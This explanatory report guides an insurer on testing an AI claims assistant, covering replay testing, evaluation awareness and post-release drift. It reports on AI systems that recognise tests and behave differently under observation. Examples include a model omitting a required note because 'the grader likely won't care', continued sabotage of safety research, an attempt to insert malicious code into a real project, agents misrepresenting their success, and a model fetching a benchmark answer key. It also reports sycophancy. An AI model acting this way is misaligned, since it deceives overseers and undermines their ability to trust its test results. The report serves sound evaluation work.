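These limits hold only if the grader misses nothing, and they apply to the product as a whole. With only about 250 Polish messages in a replay of 5,000, a failure that occurs only in Polish could affect more than 1% of Polish answers without appearing in the replay.

False alarms are the main drawback. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, the handlers must read about 200 harmless answers in a replay of 20,000 answers, perhaps to find three real promises of payment. That is still far less work than reading all 20,000.

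Comparing versions takes more data than finding a failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, the insurer needs about 4,700 answers from each version. For a rise from 0.05% to 0.1%, it needs about 47,000, which is more than two months of traffic. It can reduce these numbers somewhat by comparing the two versions' answers to the same messages.

### Simulated customers

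Before launch, the insurer has no conversations with the assistant to replay. It could use old chats between customers and claims handlers, although people may write differently to a machine. It could also have a language model play the customer, as the bank Nubank did in Brazil for an assistant that handles questions about payment cards.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of that assistant. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in between. A random ranking of four versions would be at least this close one time in six. The correlation between real and simulated failure scores was 0.74, and for one version the scores were 12 percentage points apart. A simpler simulator, with less planning of the simulated customers and their requests,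 ranked the best version last.

The simulated customers also wrote far too much. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones. An insurer testing with simulated customers like these could miss how the model responds when someone types only "pipe burst, covered?"

The simulation was more useful for choosing what to try next. Nubank's team screened 29 configurations of other models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. Their preferred model failed to retrieve the right information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use, so they revised its prompt before any customer saw it. In a later live trial, the share of cases customers resolved without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

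Simulated customers can respond to what the assistant says, which a replay of a single answer doesn't allow. The insurer could use simulated customers before launch to find failures that build up over several messages. Once it has real conversations, it could replay those to estimate how often failures occur.

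## Models that recognise they are being tested

Another advantage of replayed conversations over most tests is that a model rarely recognises them as tests. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves more carefully in tests than in deployment, its published failure rates will understate how often it fails for the insurer, however many cases the developer ran.

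### How researchers measure it

The simplest method is to ask. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had 12 models read 413 transcripts of tests and 333 transcripts of real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The share of answers pointing to a test is the transcript's score:

P(test) = answers pointing to a test / questions asked

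The AUC, the measure Epic used for its sepsis program, is here the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. The reported values ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three big commercial developers had the highest AUC in its family.

These figures depend on the questions and the transcripts. Using one fixed set of questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered the AUC by up to 0.08. In one experiment, every model rated the real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most lifelike, so a developer could get a different result for the same model by comparing its tests with another company's real conversations.

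Asking a model whether it is being tested shows only that it can recognise a test when prompted. To find out whether it raises the possibility unprompted, researchers search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this might be a test". The results depend on what counts as a mention. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) include hedged suspicions and comments about being in a sandbox or an artificial scenario.

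This second method misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down, which can be most of it. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Opus 5 pairs made up of one of its tests and one example of real use, and asked the model to tell them apart. It was right 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet when nobody asked, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

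How often a model identifies tests and how often it mentions them can move in opposite directions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites the Institute's results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned them in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer that published only the rates of mention would have seemed to report an improvement.

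Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple programs to separate test prompts from real ones by reading that activity, and reached an AUC above 0.7 in all six models it studied. In one case, Anthropic used its tool for translating internal activity into short descriptions to examine an early version of Opus 5 as it audited expenses. Two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice, and the model wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same moment, the tool produced descriptions such as "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt didn't mention a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

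That example would worry an insurer, but it comes from the same flagged conversations as the tool's findings on made-up facts, so it can't show how common this is. A signal inside the model also doesn't prove that the model acted on it, and a program trained to spot tests may be responding to another difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their format. Outside evaluators usually can't examine a model's internals, and Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for developers, argues that they need this access to detect awareness that a model doesn't voice.

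### GPT-5.2 in tests, in real use and in simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* includes the most useful comparison for deployers, because it applies the same measures to tests and real traffic. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified the model's conversations, and monitoring programs read its reasoning. The last column counts what OpenAI calls "metagaming", which is reasoning about oversight, such as how a grader will score the answer.

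| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
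| SWE-bench programming problems | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| OpenAI's private coding tasks | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME maths problems | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI's private question set | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every standard test when asked, including private ones it was unlikely to have seen. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It mistook 5% of real conversations for tests, largely ones in which people were trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

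The rate of reasoning about graders varied far more, from under 1% on the private question set to 76% on the tests for reward hacking. A model that recognises a maths problem as a test item mostly just solves it, but in the tests of conduct, GPT-5.2 usually also considered how someone would judge it.

Simulated deployment came close to real traffic on all three measures. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, which is the easiest case. A replay can still look artificial to a newer model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, showed test awareness at a rate of 9.6% in simulated coding tasks.

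### What the evaluators say about their own results

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage safety research. In one version of the test, the model took over work that an AI had already begun sabotaging, and it actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be as high as about 0.5%. The Institute also says it "cannot be confident" that good performance in its evaluation represents behaviour in deployment, because models may recognise a test and act on that without saying so. Running more samples would not remove this doubt, since they would only measure the model's behaviour in that test more precisely.

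Apollo Research reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

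The highest figure so far is from December 2026, when a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The figure for Opus 5 was only 9.8%, but the Institute attributes this mainly to new methods for making its tests realistic, so the two figures may not be comparable.

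The insurer can't avoid the problem by choosing a developer from another country. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, according to a research lab, Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen from near zero to almost the American level within a few months.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

None of these percentages shows that recognising a test changed a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites one study in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. In another study it cites, models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would.

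The best evidence comes from experiments that change whether the model recognises a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes work in which removing this awareness made covert misbehaviour more common and adding it made covert misbehaviour less common. Hobbhahn also reports that when Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This would be expected if awareness had been improving the test results, but the suppression could also have disturbed the model in other ways.

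*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simpler experiment that does not involve the models' internals. peralice gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, no added line | Took the shortcut, told of the benchmark |
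|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the added line, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut about four-fifths less often, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed. peralice tested only one environment over a couple of days and calls the result very tentative. But it shows how awareness of being tested can distort comparisons between models as well as their individual scores. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line and 7.6 times as often with it. The newer model did better in both cases, but a buyer who saw only the results with the line would greatly overestimate the improvement.

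Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse in it than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured made a large difference, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

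The proposed explanation is that models guess what a test is for and sometimes guess wrong. An assistant that finds a claim file marked "restricted" might assume the test rewards persistence and open the file, though it would have stopped in real use. The models with the largest gaps also misstated the test's purpose most often, which fits this explanation. The explanation also implies that a test can overstate or understate a failure rate, so the insurer can't correct for test awareness by adding a margin to every rate.

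An incident in July 2026 gives developers a good reason not to dismiss a bad test result because the model thought nothing was real. During one of the AI Security Institute's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project that had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

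Developers rarely publish how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would have done without that awareness.

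This objection is strong because the 43% can't be used to adjust any other figure. Suppose an audit finds a failure in 1% of transcripts. Without awareness, the rate could be as high as 44%, if the model would have failed in every transcript where awareness shaped a choice, or as low as zero, if awareness caused the failures the audit found. Only an experiment that varies awareness, or a comparison with real use, can narrow that range.

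### Which claims to deployers suffer most

Claims about restraint are the most likely to be undermined when a model recognises tests. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tells customers that they can delegate tasks with greater confidence, and gives results from a test with very difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. Astra may well be more restrained, but it also mentions tests more often than Sol, so it may have scored better because it recognised the test. The two percentages can't show which explanation is right. They support telling a deployer that Astra stayed within bounds in this test much better than they support promising that it will do so in the deployer's claims database.

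Claims about honesty and rule-following in agent tasks have the same weakness, because the model chooses between doing what it should and doing something easier. For these claims, figures from real use are more useful than a cleaner test score. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. The sessions were not staged, though they involved programmers rather than policyholders.

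Recognising a test has the least effect on a model's factual accuracy on fixed questions, because knowing that a question is a test doesn't help the model work out how much water damage an insurance policy covers. A model could still deliberately answer badly. Anthropic looked for this in 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and generally saw no sign of underperformance that would have affected the results, although reading transcripts can miss what a model doesn't write down.

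Web access weakens even this kind of claim. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-research benchmark and obtained the answer key. A closed-book test avoids this problem.

Hallucination rates may depend partly on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Recognising a test doesn't change which facts the model has learned, but it may change whether the model guesses or abstains, since that can depend on how it expects the answer to be scored. An insurer should therefore trust a developer's accuracy figure somewhat more than its abstention rate.

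For any statement the developer makes about the model's conduct, the insurer can ask how often the model recognised the test, how the developer measured this, and whether telling the model the test's purpose changed the result. The insurer can also make its own tests harder to recognise by removing obvious clues, such as a customer called "Test User" with policy number 12345, or a perfectly punctuated message that sets out every fact of a claim in order.

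The insurer could check the result by mixing 100 real conversations with 100 invented ones and asking the model, in several wordings, which are which. If the model labels about half of them correctly, its behaviour in the invented conversations is better evidence of how it will treat customers. If it labels 95% correctly, the insurer should find out what made the invented ones recognisable and rewrite them before relying on the failure rate.

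## Behaviour that changes after release

A test that a model can't recognise still describes only the system that existed on the day of the test. Suppose a developer finds in January that its model invents a policy term in 3% of answers. By June that figure could be wrong even if the insurer has changed nothing:

- The developer may have put a newer version of the model behind the same name.
- It may have changed a filter, a default setting or, in its own products, the system prompt.
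- A fault in its servers may be corrupting some replies.
- Attackers may have found a new method.
- Customers may be asking about different things.

### What a snapshot holds constant

Developers often offer API customers both a general name, which points to the newest version of a model, and a snapshot, usually named with a date, whose trained parameters stay the same. In ChatGPT, "GPT-4o" was a general name. OpenAI released five major updates under it in about a year, each with new training.

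An insurer that uses a snapshot avoids that kind of change. But the developer's classifiers, and the software and hardware that run the model, can still change. Settings such as how long the model reasons can also change, unless the insurer sets them itself instead of using the defaults.

Developers also retire snapshots. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists the shutdowns of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it will have been available for about 16 months. The insurer will probably have to repeat its tests on a new model about that often, whether or not it wants to switch.

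### Variation within one release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, also tracked weekly failure rates in real ChatGPT traffic. At the median, the rates varied more during a single release than between one release and the next. Above the 75th percentile, they varied more between releases, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

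This doesn't show that an unchanged system drifts by itself, because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these releases. People's use of ChatGPT also varies with the season and the news. Weekly rates vary by chance too, because a week contains far fewer conversations than a whole release. If a failure occurs in 6 of every 100,000 replies and a weekly sample has 50,000 replies, the grader would find three cases on average, but could easily find one in one week and six the next.

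An insurer that writes its own system prompt and uses a fixed snapshot of the model avoids some of these causes, but its customers will still change. The finding is a reason to run a full test at every upgrade, when large jumps are most likely, and smaller tests regularly in between.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. A claims assistant with this fault might agree with an angry customer that their policy must cover a burst pipe.

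The update had passed OpenAI's review. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts. It had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked it.

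The A/B test was a poor check for this failure because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem, so the same preference may have shaped both the model and the A/B results used to approve it. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

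Customers got little warning because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't actively announce it. Its release notes also lacked detail. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) dates the company's first public explanation to late on 29 April. OpenAI published its fuller account on 2 May.

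OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had mostly used its hallucination and deception tests to track progress, so a model's release in early 2025 did not mean it had passed a hallucination test.

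### Serving faults in August and September 2025

Answers can also get worse while the model's parameters stay the same. Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers lowered the quality of some Claude responses. The timeline is in McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025):

- **Misrouting.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers then made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
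- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely words probable. English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- **Lost words.** A fault in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

These percentages count affected requests, many of which may still have received a good answer. That is partly why Anthropic missed the problem. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

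Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change. It opened an incident on its status page in early September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) first described the misrouting on 9 September, five weeks after it began and several days after a fix. The notice said the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and that the impact had increased from 29 August. Anthropic published the 16% figure in its full report on 17 September. "A small percentage" may have been accurate for the period as a whole, but it would have misled a deployer trying to explain bad answers from 31 August.

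Three insurers using Sonnet 4 that week could have had quite different experiences if each reached it through a different service. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults did not affect those services.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also replaced the faulty method of choosing words with an exact one. This repair could also change behaviour slightly, and Anthropic suggested that some users might want to adjust their sampling settings again.

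### Changes and withdrawals in 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
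| A system prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

The last of these was an instruction that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality. When it later removed instructions one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. The insurer could cause a similar drop with a single line in its own system prompt, so it should treat its own edits as a source of drift too.

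The changes did not affect the API, but they did reach Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit that other companies use to build agents. A deployer using the kit could have had worse results without changing its model or prompt. Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting inside the product. It explained the other two changes in late April, after dealing with them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected suggestions that it had not been transparent.

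Claude Fable 5 changed several times within weeks of its launch on 9 June. At first, its safeguard against being used to build rival frontier models made its help less effective without any notice to the user. Anthropic had disclosed this only in the system card. After an outcry, Anthropic said it would use the visible fallback to Opus 4.8 instead, according to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A hidden safeguard like this is especially bad for deployers, who can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

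Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a US government order arrived at 5:21pm on 12 June, barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. It understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic had seen the technique demonstrated and said it had exposed only minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

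Access to Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)) with a new classifier that could wrongly flag harmless requests (Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). Anthropic also rewrote the biology classifier in the weeks after launch to allow more harmless uses. The new classifier would tend to increase refusals of harmless requests and the rewrite would tend to reduce them, so a refusal rate from launch day could be too low or too high.

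Deployers can also lose a model for commercial reasons. In August, OpenAI planned to end access to its models for Cursor, a programming tool, on 12 November because of a SpaceXAI acquisition (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). Cursor had about 75 days to prepare, while Fable 5's customers had none.

### How deployers find out

In these cases, developers told customers about planned shutdowns in advance, but they usually explained drops in quality after they had fixed the problem or started to. The EU requirement to keep model documentation current would not have helped much, because a developer can't document a fault it hasn't noticed.

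Each source of information has a different gap. A change log lists deliberate changes, but OpenAI's experience shows that an entry can omit the change that matters. Deprecation notices give dates but don't describe how the replacement behaves. Status pages mostly cover whether the service is working. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026) records an incident on 10 January that lasted just over an hour. "Error rates" in such notices normally means requests that fail to return an answer, so a confident answer that invents flood cover would not be counted.

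Warnings about new jailbreaks are less regular. In June, Anthropic told customers about the reported Fable 5 technique in the same statement that told them they had lost access to the model. The insurer should ask its developer whether it will send a private alert when a new attack affects tools like the insurer's, and how quickly.

### Detecting drift with a fixed test set

The insurer can check for changes itself by asking the same questions every week:

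1. Choose 500 questions from past conversations, with enough Polish questions and long policies to report those separately. Save the policy wordings that go with them.
2. Run the questions through the live assistant several times in the first month to find the normal failure rate.
3. Each week, send them again as separate requests, spread over different days and hours.
4. Grade the answers with the same grader and instructions. Also regrade 50 saved answers from the first month. If those verdicts have changed, the grader has drifted.
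5. Investigate when the number of failures passes a limit set in advance.

A common limit is three standard deviations above the normal count. With *n* questions and a normal failure rate *p*,

limit = *np* + 3√(*np*(1 − *p*))

With 500 questions and a 3% failure rate, the threshold is 15 + 3 × 3.8, or about 26.4, so 27 failures would trigger an investigation. If nothing has changed, chance alone would produce a count that high about once in six or seven years of weekly tests, and probably less often, because the same questions tend to fail each week.

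If the failure rate doubles from 3% to 6%, the test has about a 74% chance of detecting the increase in the first week and a 93% chance within two weeks. For a rise to 4%, the chance is only about 7% in any one week. Pooling four weeks of results and applying the same formula raises that to about 39%.

This test would have missed the early stage of Anthropic's misrouting. At 0.8% of requests, the fault would have affected about four of the 500 questions. Even if all four answers had failed, the expected count would have risen only from 15 to 19. The routing also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so the insurer should send the questions as separate requests.

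A fixed set also can't reveal a failure that none of its questions would bring out, as OpenAI found with sycophancy. The insurer should therefore have claims handlers grade a random sample of real answers too. Comparing the two results helps to locate the cause:

| Fixed questions | Real conversations | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The model, filters, servers or the insurer's own prompt |
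| Same | Worse | New kinds of question, new attacks, or a failure the fixed set doesn't cover |
| Worse | Same | The grader, or a change that affects few real customers |
| Same | Same | No change large enough to detect |

When new attacks become public, the insurer can add them to its tests but should score them separately so that the weekly figures stay comparable.

The deployer should also run the 500 questions on a backup model every few months. A deployer that had done this before 12 June could have replaced Fable 5 that evening with a model whose failures it already knew.
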